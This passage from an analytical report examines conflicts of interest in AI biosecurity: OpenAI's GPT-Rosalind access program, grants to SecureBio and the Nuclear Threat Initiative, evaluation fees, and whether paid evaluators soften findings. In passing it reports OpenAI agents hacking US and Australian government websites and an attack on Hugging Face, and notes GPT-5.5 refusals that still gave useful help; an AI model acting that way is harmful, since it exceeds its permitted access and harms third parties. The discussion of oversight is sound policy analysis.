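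In the United States, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran one of the early studies of whether AI helps novices in a laboratory, and OpenAI is also working with Los Alamos to design proteins and catalysts. A national laboratory has many other sources of money, so this collaboration is unlikely to distort a published result. It could more easily affect which risks the laboratory chooses to study.

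Non-profit groups may be more vulnerable because they have less money. OpenAI invites non-profit biosecurity organizations to apply for free access and also relies on such organizations to evaluate its models.

Labs will probably come to depend on a particular model through ordinary work, as researchers write software around it, learn how it behaves and check their methods against its output. When the credits run out, a lab will have to pay the supplier's price or redo much of that work. OpenAI also reserves the right to revoke access to GPT-Rosalind. It needs to be able to do so if an account is misused, but a lab that relied on the model to detect outbreaks would need a substitute ready.

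Britain also has some protection. OpenAI and Anthropic compete, and Google DeepMind may become another supplier, so the lab can compare models and switch. It could preserve that choice by keeping its data and software compatible with any supplier's models. The government could also publish the terms of the credits and get a written promise that findings by the AI Security Institute will not affect the lab's access.

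The lab will also work with Britain's medicines regulator to inform the regulation of drugs designed by AI. OpenAI sells GPT-Rosalind to drug companies, which would benefit from quick approval of such drugs, so a lab that depends on OpenAI and Anthropic will help shape rules that affect their customers. The lab may be well qualified to do this, but the regulator should also take advice from scientists who receive nothing from AI developers.

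Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Reid reported that Clifford praised the government's foresight in opening the lab. Moves like his are common because few people understand both AI and government, and there is no sign that he did anything improper. But they make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the government bargained hard over the terms.

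### The risk of giving more people access

GPT-Rosalind was available only to businesses in the United States when it launched in April. OpenAI opened it to eligible organizations worldwide in June and ended the preview stage in September. It also began offering an OpenAI-managed workspace to qualified organizations without a business account. Each step gives more legitimate scientists access but also adds people who could misuse the model or lose control of an account.

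Vetting reliably keeps out anonymous novices, the main concern of most safety frameworks, but it works less well against trained insiders. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Someone like that would pass most identity checks and could present a dangerous question as part of an approved project.

The added danger is smaller than it might seem, because such a person already has expertise and a laboratory. OpenAI also reports that GPT-Rosalind does worse than GPT-5.5 Pro, a more powerful version of the general model, on tests of virology and of creating biological threats. GPT-Rosalind is dangerous mainly because it refuses fewer requests. That still matters, because the experts who tested ChatGPT agent thought AI would most help people who already had some laboratory experience.

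RAND researchers warn that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to try to develop a weapon, Hindustan Times reported. They recommend several layers, including limits on access, screening of materials and detection of misuse. With GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI has removed one layer, the real-time filter, and relies more on vetting and later monitoring. That is reasonable for a few dozen well-run institutions that OpenAI can get to know, but less so as the number grows, because OpenAI will know each customer less well and a few bad decisions will be harder to avoid.

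The benefits don't grow at the same rate. A national laboratory that designs countermeasures may gain a lot from a model that rarely refuses, whereas a group that models epidemics or studies air filters seldom needs to ask dangerous questions. OpenAI could offer the second group free use of an ordinary model with its safety filters on, and reserve GPT-Rosalind for work that those safety filters obstruct.

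## Payments to SecureBio and the Nuclear Threat Initiative

SecureBio tests OpenAI's models for biological risk, and in 2026 it accepted $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The money pays for a different part of SecureBio, one that looks for new outbreaks. In August 2026, OpenAI also chose the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that had praised OpenAI's safeguards the year before, for a much smaller award. Non-profits have no shares to sell, so any influence from these payments would probably come through gratitude or the hope of another grant.

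### What the SecureBio grant buys

SecureBio has two divisions. Its AI division evaluates models from many developers, partly with the virology test on which o3 beat most experts. Its Detection division is building an early-warning system, mainly for engineered pathogens that could otherwise spread widely before anyone noticed them.

Detection looks for pathogens that are not on any list by using metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a wastewater or nasal swab sample. Software then searches the results for signs of engineering, and an AI system helps analyze anything suspicious.

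Very little of the genetic material in sewage would come from a new virus early in an outbreak, so a laboratory has to read an enormous number of fragments to detect it. If one fragment in 500 million came from the virus, a laboratory that read 100 million fragments would miss it about four times in five, while one that read 5 billion would find about ten viral fragments.

SecureBio has set itself these goals for the year that the grant covers:

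- Cut the time between collecting a sample and having a usable result from 14 days to three.
- Raise its average output to 80 billion read pairs a week. A read pair is one fragment read from both ends.
- Extend the nasal swab program to three more cities.
- Check that the system doesn't systematically miss any class of virus, and have its own staff and hired consultants look for gaps that an attacker could exploit.

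The first goal matters most because outbreaks can grow exponentially. If infections doubled every four days, a warning 11 days sooner would come when there were about a seventh as many cases. SecureBio expects most of the extra speed to come from better organization, such as faster sample transport and automated preparation, with little new research. Its laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week but has run well below that because consumables are expensive. The goals are therefore believable, and much easier to check than most of OpenAI's own biodefense plan.

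The grant is large compared with SecureBio's earlier funding. In November 2024, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $4 million over three years for SecureBio's general work. That is about $1.3 million a year, a thirteenth of the OpenAI Foundation's one-year grant. Open Philanthropy also recommended $3.43 million for the sequencing program. Even with the new money, SecureBio can only demonstrate that fast detection is possible. It says protecting a whole country would take significantly more money and effort.

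### The Foundation and the company

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since a reorganization in October 2025, the non-profit has been called the OpenAI Foundation and the business OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time. It owned 26% of the company when the reorganization closed and will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

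The two boards were almost identical. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman and Seligman, also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI planned for a second director to give up their company seat within a year. In July 2026, it named two bank chief executives to its boards ahead of a possible stock market listing, as Dina reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026).

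The Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI. At the end of 2025, it held OpenAI shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth about $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A 1% fall in the share price would have cost it about $1.4 billion on the shares alone, about 80 times the SecureBio grant. The Foundation therefore has a financial reason to dislike an outside report that delays a major model, even though its gains are meant for charity.

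The Foundation also has a reason to want honest reports, because its Safety and Security Committee can't oversee the company well if outside evaluators tell it only what the company would like to hear.

#### The Foundation's pledges

The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025 but has promised far more. In March 2026, its chair, Taylor, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across all its programs. One of these is AI resilience, which means helping society withstand the problems that more capable AI creates. The Foundation has also pledged $25 billion to AI resilience and the life sciences together, without saying how it will divide the money or by when it will spend it.

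OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the resilience program, which covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. In June, he reported in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. In biology, the program prioritizes defenses that work regardless of the pathogen, so SecureBio's early-warning system was an obvious candidate.

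The program's model safety work includes support for independent testing, so the Foundation may later offer money directly to SecureBio's AI division. The restrictions on the present grant would not determine whether the division should accept that money.

The discussions that led to the grant began inside the company. In May 2025, the head of SecureBio's Detection division met an OpenAI employee who worked on national security policy and later introduced him to Zaremba. The employee and Zaremba then moved to the Foundation and continued the talks there. This makes the Foundation look less separate from the company than its legal form suggests, although their knowledge of SecureBio's work also put them in a good position to judge it.

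Detection also has a direct tie to the company. It is one of the organizations that use GPT-Rosalind to build biological defenses, according to Exame's *OpenAI anuncia programa de biodefesa para organizações que utilizem sua IA* (2026). SecureBio doesn't mention this in its grant announcement, though readers would have found it useful there.

### How SecureBio separates its divisions

The head of Detection has publicly raised the main worry, that the AI division might be lenient with OpenAI so that the Foundation gives Detection more money. He has also discussed whether outside defenses weaken developers' own safeguards or give OpenAI political cover, but those objections would apply even if SecureBio evaluated no models.

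SecureBio keeps the grant in a separate account and may spend it only on Detection, a restriction both sides wanted. Detection and the AI division have separate leaders, budgets and deliverables, and Detection staff do not review evaluations before publication. Neither OpenAI nor the Foundation has formal control over what anyone at SecureBio may say about a model. The AI division has a written conflict-of-interest policy, and the Foundation asked to see SecureBio's policies to check that they were robust enough.

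These rules make it hard for anyone to order a softer report, but they can't stop evaluators from knowing who funds their colleagues. The AI division's leaders were told about the application, and when the head of Detection consulted the division, its staff encouraged him to accept the grant because they did not expect it to affect their work. This suggests they meant well, but people are poor judges of whether money will influence them.

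A one-year grant also makes the problem worse, because SecureBio will soon want to renew it. If Detection hires staff and expands to new cities, losing the Foundation's support in 2027 would hurt more than never having had it. A critic argued that a multi-year grant would have been a better sign of independence. The head of Detection replied that SecureBio had asked for only one year, which he thought might have been a strategic mistake. A longer grant, paid in advance, would give evaluators less reason to worry about their colleagues' next application.

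The head of Detection has promised to speak out if anyone uses Detection's funding to pressure the AI division, and to resign if necessary. This would help against an explicit threat, but he considers one unlikely. He is more worried that evaluators will slowly become more generous without anyone asking them to, in which case there might never be a point when resigning made sense.

### What one critical evaluation proves

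The best evidence of SecureBio's independence comes from April 2026, when its AI division tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release. Months of talks about the grant had gone well, but the Foundation had not yet decided, so SecureBio had the most to lose then from annoying it. The AI division found that the model usually steered dangerous requests toward safer answers, but that some of its apparent refusals still contained useful help. It published the evaluation while the application was pending, and the Foundation later approved the grant.

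The published criticism is good evidence that the evaluator has not been bought, but weak evidence that money has not made it slightly more lenient. Suppose an evaluator unaffected by money would publish such criticism nine times in ten, and one that had been bought would do so one time in ten. A reader who initially thought the two equally likely should, after seeing the criticism, be 90% confident that the evaluator is unaffected. But an evaluator that had become slightly too lenient might still publish it seven times in ten. A reader who initially thought that evaluator and an unaffected one equally likely should be only about 56% confident that the evaluator is unaffected.

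Two descriptions of the same evaluation illustrate how hard it would be to notice if an evaluator softened its findings. The head of Detection has called the model's safeguards "illusory" on several of the tests. The summary describes refusals in open-ended conversations as "relatively robust" and says that SecureBio is uncertain whether a determined user could get around them. The difference is probably innocent, since he was describing the most worrying result and the summary covers everything. Still, an evaluator who wanted to please OpenAI could soften its findings considerably through emphasis, without changing any scores.

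The criticism also had few consequences for OpenAI, which released GPT-5.5 and included a section on SecureBio's evaluation in the model's system card. A finding that a model had reached the Critical threshold in biology would be a much harder test of independence, because it could halt the model's development. There is no public case of such a finding.

Comparing a series of evaluations would be more informative than looking at one episode. OpenAI also lists a biological evaluation of GPT-5.5 by CAISI, a US government center that tests AI models. If SecureBio and CAISI tested the same models in similar ways, and SecureBio's judgments became steadily milder than CAISI's after the grant, outsiders would have reason to be suspicious. They could make this comparison only if both organizations published enough detail.

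### The evaluation fee

OpenAI also paid SecureBio's costs for the GPT-5.5 evaluation. SecureBio therefore has several financial ties to companies whose models it tests.

| Tie | Source | Who benefits at SecureBio | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant for early warning | OpenAI Foundation | Detection division | $17.2 million for one year |
| Fee for evaluating GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | AI division | Undisclosed |
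| Use of GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI | Detection division | Undisclosed |
| Personal donations | Anthropic employees | Unspecified | Undisclosed |

The head of Detection considers the fee a closer tie than the grant because the developer pays it directly to the people who evaluate its model. With the grant, there is at least a division between the money and the evaluators. He says such fees are common in AI evaluation.

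He is right that the fee reaches the evaluators more directly, but it isn't necessarily the stronger incentive. A payment that only covers costs leaves no profit, and it is probably much smaller than $17.2 million. How much it matters depends on how far the AI division relies on such payments. The division could carry on without OpenAI's business if OpenAI supplied 5% of its budget, but might have to dismiss staff if OpenAI supplied half. Readers would therefore learn more from the share of the division's income that comes from each developer than from the fact that a developer paid.

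SecureBio has published the rules its AI division follows. It asks companies to cover the cost of some evaluations and accepts no money for others, and it promises to disclose in every public report whether it received funding. It never takes payment that depends on the result. Developers see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't have unfavorable findings removed. SecureBio also keeps some of its test questions secret from outsiders so it can check whether a model does well only on questions that may have leaked.

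Many of these rules come from AEF-1, a standard SecureBio wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test models. The evaluators have thus set their own standard, much as the developers have, but readers can still use it to hold SecureBio to specific promises, such as controlling its own methods. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on a later OpenAI model, reports that OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model but that SecureBio decided how to test it.

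#### Access may matter more than money

Even evaluators who accept no fees need access to unreleased models, and developers decide who gets it and on what terms. The head of Detection regards this as by far the most worrying incentive in the field, because it gives evaluators a reason to write about companies in a way that protects their own access. Developers commonly give evaluators little time, or let them test a model only with its safeguards on, which makes it impossible to measure what the model could do with the safeguards off.

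SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days, from April 2 to 9, with OpenAI's separate filter for biological content switched off. The model itself still refused requests, often enough in some tests to limit what SecureBio could conclude. SecureBio promises to say publicly when its access is inadequate, but it can't make a developer improve the terms.

The head of Detection would like governments to require outside evaluations. A developer could then no longer avoid scrutiny by turning away its critics, but it might still be able to choose the friendliest evaluator unless the government also controlled that choice. Financial audits have a similar problem, since the law can require an audit and still let the company choose and pay the auditor.

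### Could SecureBio have found other money?

Some of SecureBio's other donors are Anthropic employees. The head of Detection thinks their gifts raise the same concern, because SecureBio also evaluates Anthropic's models. These donors know people whose work SecureBio judges, and many of them presumably own Anthropic shares, though they give as individuals and might not be troubled by a harsh report on Claude.

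Having friends at both companies makes SecureBio somewhat less likely to favor one over the other, but it does not prevent a bias that suits both, such as being slow to conclude that the newest models are too dangerous to release.

Detection's head says that refusing only money linked to OpenAI would have delayed its work by about six months. He would count donations from Anthropic employees, and probably grants from Coefficient Giving, as money linked to AI developers. If Detection had refused all such money, he says, raising funds would have been extremely hard, and it would probably have had to shrink drastically or do work that it considered less valuable.

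His estimate also supports his own decision, so it warrants some caution. But if it is roughly right, a rule against all AI-linked money would protect SecureBio's independence but prevent much of its work. A narrower rule is more practical. Detection, which doesn't rate models, could take the Foundation's money, while the AI division accepted less from the developers it evaluates. SecureBio already declines payment for some evaluations and could do so more often, but someone else would then have to pay for the testing.

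### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's praise and its grant

In 2025, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, NTI published Teran's assessment of the product's biological safeguards, *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Teran praised OpenAI for rating the model High without definitive evidence, publishing a detailed system card, using outside testers, and monitoring the product continuously.

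In the assessment, Teran also raised doubts about how well the safeguards would resist attempts to get around them, how OpenAI would vet researchers for trusted access, and how quickly it would notice someone misusing the model. Teran wrote that the real test would be how the protections performed over the following months.

In August 2026, OpenAI selected 14 organizations from more than 400 applicants for grants meant to help ensure that advances in AI benefit everyone. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to* reports that NTI was one of them. OpenAI committed $1 million in cash to the group and offered each organization up to $1 million in model credits. NTI's share of the cash is not public. If the cash were split equally, each organization would receive about $71,000, and its credits could be worth 14 times as much at OpenAI's prices.

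NTI will use the grant to study how AI developers and biosecurity experts can warn one another about biological risks from AI. Laws differ between countries, and people may not know what they are allowed to tell a foreign colleague or a competing laboratory. NTI wants to identify these barriers and find ways to overcome them. It will use the credits to help tag and analyze information. Hayley Severance, who helps run NTI's biological program, told Scientific American that she was worried about sophisticated actors becoming able to do even more.

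This project is valuable, and it requires good relations with developers whether or not they pay for it. A system for sharing warnings would not work well if OpenAI refused to contribute any, so NTI has a practical reason as well as a financial one to stay on good terms with the company.

#### Why the order of events is not evidence of influence

NTI praised OpenAI in 2025 and received a grant from it about a year later. This sequence does not show that OpenAI rewarded the praise or that NTI offered it in the hope of getting money. NTI is well known in a small field and could easily have won the grant on the merits of its proposal. The praise was also reasonable, since OpenAI had taken a real precaution, and Teran did not hide the open questions. An organization that thinks developers can be persuaded to act responsibly is likely both to praise them when they do and to apply for their grants.

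If the grant has any influence, it is more likely to affect NTI's future writing. NTI may hesitate to criticize a company that supplies its credits, or may come to see OpenAI as a colleague. There is no public sign of either so far.

To judge the relationship, a reader would most need to know how much cash and credit NTI received and what share of its biological program's budget this represents. A grant of $71,000 would matter little to a program that spends $10 million a year, but a lot to one that spends $500,000. It would also help to know whether NTI or Teran had any paid work, free model access or funding discussions with OpenAI before the 2025 assessment, and whether OpenAI saw the text before publication.

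OpenAI could publish who chose the 14 winners and by what criteria. If nearly all the winners had praised the company and the unsuccessful applicants mostly had not, that would support the idea that OpenAI rewards praise, although critics may also be less likely to apply. The idea would look weaker if the winners included several of its public critics. NTI can take the simpler step of stating the size of the grant at the top of anything it publishes about OpenAI's safeguards.

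## How outside observers judge the conflicts of interest

People in the biosecurity field worry mainly that developers' money will soften safety evaluations and make the companies look more responsible than they are. Critics outside the field rarely discuss the biodefense deals and tend to argue instead that the companies' warnings about biological weapons are good for business. The worry about softer evaluations is the best supported, mostly by evidence from other industries.

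### Which ties give a developer the most leverage

| Tie | Main cases | Judgment it could distort | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | OpenAI in Valthos and Red Queen Bio | OpenAI's public statements about the threat; Red Queen Bio's tests of OpenAI's models | Statements too alarming; tests could go either way |
| Grant | OpenAI Foundation to SecureBio; OpenAI to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) | The recipient's view of OpenAI | Too lenient |
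| Credits and access | Rosalind Biodefense; Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab | The view of laboratories and governments that rely on the models | Too lenient |
| Evaluation fee | OpenAI to SecureBio | The evaluator's findings about the model it is testing | Too lenient |
| Pooled research money | Frontier Model Forum to the laboratory trial of novices | The choice of what to study | Toward questions that suit the industry |
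| In-house biology | Google with Isomorphic Labs; Anthropic's laboratory | The developer's own safety ratings | Too lenient, because its biologists want a model that answers freely |

How easily a developer can withdraw its support matters at least as much as the amount. Red Queen Bio keeps the money from its seed round whatever it later finds out about OpenAI's models, although it may want more in a later round. The recipient of a one-year grant has to ask again when it runs out. A developer can refuse an evaluator access to its next unreleased model without giving a reason, and it loses almost nothing by doing so.

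It also matters how directly the money reaches the person making the judgment. Fees and access to unreleased models are the most worrying ties by both measures. Shares in start-ups are less worrying, except when a start-up tests its investor's models.

### A few hours of revenue

The SecureBio grant and Red Queen Bio's entire seed round are both tiny compared with OpenAI's revenue, which was $13 billion in 2025 (Stan, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, 2026) and about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026).

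| | SecureBio grant | Red Queen Bio seed round (all investors) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $17.2 million | $15 million |
| Share of OpenAI's 2025 revenue | 0.13% | 0.12% |
| Time OpenAI needed to take in that much in the third quarter of 2026 | 3.8 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Size for the recipient | More than three times a generous estimate of what its two largest known earlier grants provided in a year | 42% of all the money it had raised by September 2026 |

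OpenAI's revenue isn't spare money, since the company spent $34 billion in 2025 and had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue is also the wrong measure for the grant in one respect, because the Foundation is a separate legal entity and gave its own money. The $17.2 million grant was about 0.01% of the value of the Foundation's OpenAI shares at the end of 2025, but about 42% of everything it gave away that year.

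The estimate for SecureBio uses the two grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. Together they would have provided about $4.8 million in one year if SecureBio had spent the entire sequencing grant in that year. SecureBio has other donors, so this isn't its whole budget. Some of its work is funded by very small grants, such as the $37,000 it received in 2025 to measure how groups of experts perform on its virology test, according to Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025). The Foundation's grant would have paid for more than 460 such studies.

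If the money distorts anyone's judgment, it is more likely to be the recipient's than OpenAI's. OpenAI has no financial reason to protect a few million dollars of start-up shares by changing its rating of a model worth billions. A non-profit might well hesitate to upset a donor that pays for much of its work.

### Selling both the hazard and the remedy

In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI asked the US Congress for protection against a threat that "their own technology has helped create", as Fortune (2026) put it. OpenAI also owns shares in companies that sell such protection. When the head of SecureBio's Detection division told his team about his first call with an OpenAI employee, the team mainly responded that OpenAI could start by not making models that help attackers create pandemics.

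This complaint is partly about incentives, because a company that profits from a remedy has less reason to remove the hazard. It is also about fairness, because someone who has never used ChatGPT would still be exposed to an engineered virus and might pay for the antibodies through taxes. Few people object to car makers selling both cars and airbags, but drivers choose to buy their cars.

The incentive is too small to matter much. If OpenAI owned a quarter of Red Queen Bio and the start-up became worth $1 billion, the stake would be worth $250 million, or a little over two days of OpenAI's revenue at its recent rate. Rival developers are also improving their models' biological skills, so the world would need better defenses even if OpenAI stopped.

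That doesn't answer the complaint about fairness. OpenAI could largely answer it by promising to give any profit from its biodefense shares to public health. This promise would cost OpenAI very little and would also make its warnings about biological weapons easier to believe.

### Whether better defenses make developers careless

A developer that expects someone else to detect an outbreak early may worry less about releasing a model that could help cause one. The head of SecureBio's Detection division has raised this concern about his own grant. One of his critics feared that the work would give OpenAI license to advance biological capabilities.

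He accepts that the effect is probably real but thinks it is small compared with the legal, moral and reputational reasons for a company to keep its safeguards. His system would flag an attack earlier, but people would still fall ill, and it covers only one of several routes to large-scale biological harm. He also points out that if better defenses did more harm than good by making developers careless, it would make sense to increase the danger deliberately to frighten them into acting, which seems like a terrible idea.

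The critic replied that these pressures had plainly not made OpenAI careful, given its models' attack on Hugging Face. The head of Detection agreed that they were too weak. But if commercial pressure is already pushing OpenAI to move as fast as it can, a better warning system is unlikely to speed it up noticeably. This argument is persuasive for one grant but less so for biodefense as a whole, because many such projects together could change what a company considers an acceptable risk.

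Some safety frameworks allow better biodefense to lower a model's assessed risk. Google's critical level for biology depends on how much a model adds to expected harm. If a model added 100 expected deaths a year and a new warning system halved the toll of every attack, the model would add only 50. It could then fall below the critical level without any change to the model or its filters. Reclassifying it would be reasonable if the warning system covered the whole country and had worked in realistic tests, but reckless if the system covered only a few cities.

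No developer appears to have publicly cited outside biodefense as a reason to weaken its safeguards. Developers could make such a decision less likely by promising to count only defenses that already work at national scale, and by letting someone else judge whether a defense meets that standard.

### Whether paid assessors go easy on developers

Conrad Stosz, who used to lead CAISI, the US government center that tests AI models, has criticized AI companies' plans for outside evaluation. He told the Associated Press, in *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), that the companies are promising to set their own terms for audits and pick their own evaluators instead of asking for more oversight from CAISI. Stosz made this criticism even though he now works for Transluce, an evaluation group that might get some of the work.

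Andrew Strait, who recently left the UK AI Security Institute, told the same reporter that there are no universal standards for testing the safety of AI systems. An evaluator can therefore be too lenient without breaking any rule, because describing a model's refusals as "relatively robust" is a judgment call. A financial auditor who ignores a missing million dollars, by contrast, has violated a written standard.

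Conflicts of interest also arise with funders that don't make AI models. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that a supposedly independent UN panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. The UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), a hostile opinion column, points out that Dustin Moskovitz, an early backer of Anthropic, helps fund AI journalism through his philanthropy. Moskovitz is also the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which recommended SecureBio's earlier grants. An evaluator that refuses all money from AI companies may therefore still depend on one of Anthropic's first investors.

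People also move from evaluating AI models to working for the companies that develop them. Zhang, who led the study that found AI models made novices much more accurate on computer-based biology tasks, has worked at OpenAI since June, according to Hindustan Times. The study reported a large and worrying effect, so there is no sign that the prospect of a job softened its findings. But in a small field, many evaluators must know that a developer could be their next employer.

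The best reply is that evaluators have published findings developers would not have liked. Transluce, which has worked with OpenAI, revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had hacked US and Australian government websites. An evaluator that hid such problems would also risk the reputation that gives its approval value to developers. But these cases, like SecureBio's criticism of GPT-5.5, can't show whether paid evaluators are slightly too generous on average.

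#### Evidence from medicine and tobacco

Medical researchers have compared enough studies to look for an average effect of company sponsorship. The best-known comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. It combined the results of 75 papers on how sponsorship relates to the findings of drug and medical device studies.

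Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that a product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 unsponsored studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

The usual checks of study quality didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of these checks and better on blinding, which keeps participants or researchers from knowing who received the treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. It is therefore only partly reassuring when a developer says its evaluators use sound methods, because bias can enter through the choice of question and comparison or the way the authors describe the result.

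There are several reasons not to apply these figures directly to AI:

- The clearest results concern whether a product works, while biosecurity evaluators measure whether it is dangerous. For harmful effects, the review had only four papers to combine, and its estimate of 1.37 had an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is too wide to support a conclusion.
- A drug company nearly always wants its drug to succeed, whereas an AI developer's preferred result is less obvious.
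- The review compared studies that already existed, so part of the difference could arise because companies pay for large trials mainly when a drug already looks promising.
- Drug companies often design the trials they sponsor. SecureBio promises to control its own methods, though the developer still controls access to the model.

Tobacco research is a closer comparison in one respect, because the question was whether a product caused harm. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Among authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. This result is better treated as a worst case than as a prediction for AI, because tobacco companies deliberately funded efforts to create doubt about the harms of smoking for decades,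 and nothing similar has come to light among AI developers.

Paid AI evaluations are still likely to have some bias. Given the evidence from medicine, the bias is probably modest and more likely to affect the choice of tests and the wording of conclusions than the scores. This is a reason to give more weight to an evaluator's raw results than to its summary.

### Whether donations buy political cover

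The objection to the SecureBio grant that most worries the head of Detection is that OpenAI could cite the grant as proof that the company is dealing with biological risk, even though the Foundation made it, and so escape pressure to do something more costly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, made a similar accusation to the Associated Press, saying he believes the companies' calls to slow AI development weaken the political will to act. He wasn't discussing biodefense grants, but a donation could have the same effect.

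Brian Mittendorf, who teaches accounting at Ohio State University, raised a related question with the Associated Press when the Foundation announced its plan to spend $1 billion. Claw Times reported that he wanted to know whether OpenAI's wealth was serving a charitable purpose, but thought it equally important whether its product was serving humanity. The Foundation can't settle the second question through grants, however generous they are.

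Anthropic has used a gift to answer criticism of its safety record. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, after the policy advocate Nathan Calvin questioned that record, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of costly things it had done. The list included very strict biological filters and a recent contribution of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. The filters answer Calvin well because they make Claude harder to misuse. Giving away stock is a good response to a charge of greed, but it doesn't make any of Anthropic's models safer.

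One reply is that early warning for engineered viruses is a strange choice for a funder seeking publicity, since many people still consider such viruses science fiction. The OpenAI Foundation already supports more popular causes. In December 2025, it gave $40.5 million to 208 community organizations across the United States, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. It later gave another $9.5 million through the same fund and committed $50 million more for 2026. Those grants would probably win more goodwill from voters and local politicians than paying to sequence sewage for signs of new viruses.

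The donation also works as cover only if it persuades someone. A clear case would be lawmakers dropping a safety law because a company that opposed it pointed to its biodefense spending. There seems to be no public example yet. The simplest protection is for recipients to keep criticizing the company and asking for regulation after taking the money, as the head of Detection has done.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

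David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser, is the best-known holder of this view. On a podcast in May 2025, he accused Anthropic of seeking headlines with "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern". One of his examples was Anthropic's earlier warnings about biological weapons, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article that strongly favors him. He thought the companies were exaggerating the danger of AI far beyond the evidence, though he didn't deny that it could be dangerous.

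That October, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Regulatory capture means an industry gets the government to write or apply rules in its favor. Large developers can afford lawyers, evaluators and long approval processes more easily than start-ups can. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the leading companies were using safety to build a "moat" and present themselves as the safest choice for investors.

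The conflict-of-interest argument is stronger for biology than for most other risks, because biological weapons are one of the best reasons to restrict open-weight models. A convincing warning about them therefore helps companies that keep their weights private, such as Anthropic, compete with those that release theirs. Wilcox makes this accusation directly.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, has a different objection, which would apply even if every warning about biology were accurate. She told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from current dangers, such as the use of AI in military systems that already kill people.

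#### What the companies and their allies reply

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone. California's Senate Bill 53, which Anthropic supported, follows this approach by requiring only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework. In August 2026, Amodei answered the investor Gavin Baker, who had accused him of turning the public against AI. Amodei said many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). Sacks replied that rich industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules they want.

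Each of these observers describes something that happens. Who benefits from a particular rule depends on its terms, and Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI bill is some evidence against the company. The bill would have overridden a good deal of state law, and thezvi thought it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. The draft supports Sacks's suspicion better than the biological warnings do, because it shows what Anthropic asked for.

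The June letter on DNA orders is evidence in the companies' favor. According to the trade publication GEN, the signatories hold a wide range of views on AI policy and want mandatory screening of both DNA orders and the equipment that makes DNA. Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) lists the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, among the signatories. Neither runs a company that sells AI models. The proposal also wouldn't handicap rival AI developers. It is still convenient for the AI companies, because DNA suppliers would have to do the screening.

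The laboratory evidence is mixed. The trial of mid-2025 models found no clear improvement in novices' ability to complete the core tasks, so Sacks had reason to doubt the more dramatic warnings of that year. But Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out significant help from Claude Opus 4, and the trial's nine completions were too few to rule that out. Anthropic's strict biology filters also count against the idea that it wants only to frighten regulators.

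A company can benefit from warning about a real danger, so its conflict of interest alone doesn't show that it is exaggerating. But the conflict is a reason to look for confirmation from people who don't benefit from the warning.

### What would limit the conflicts

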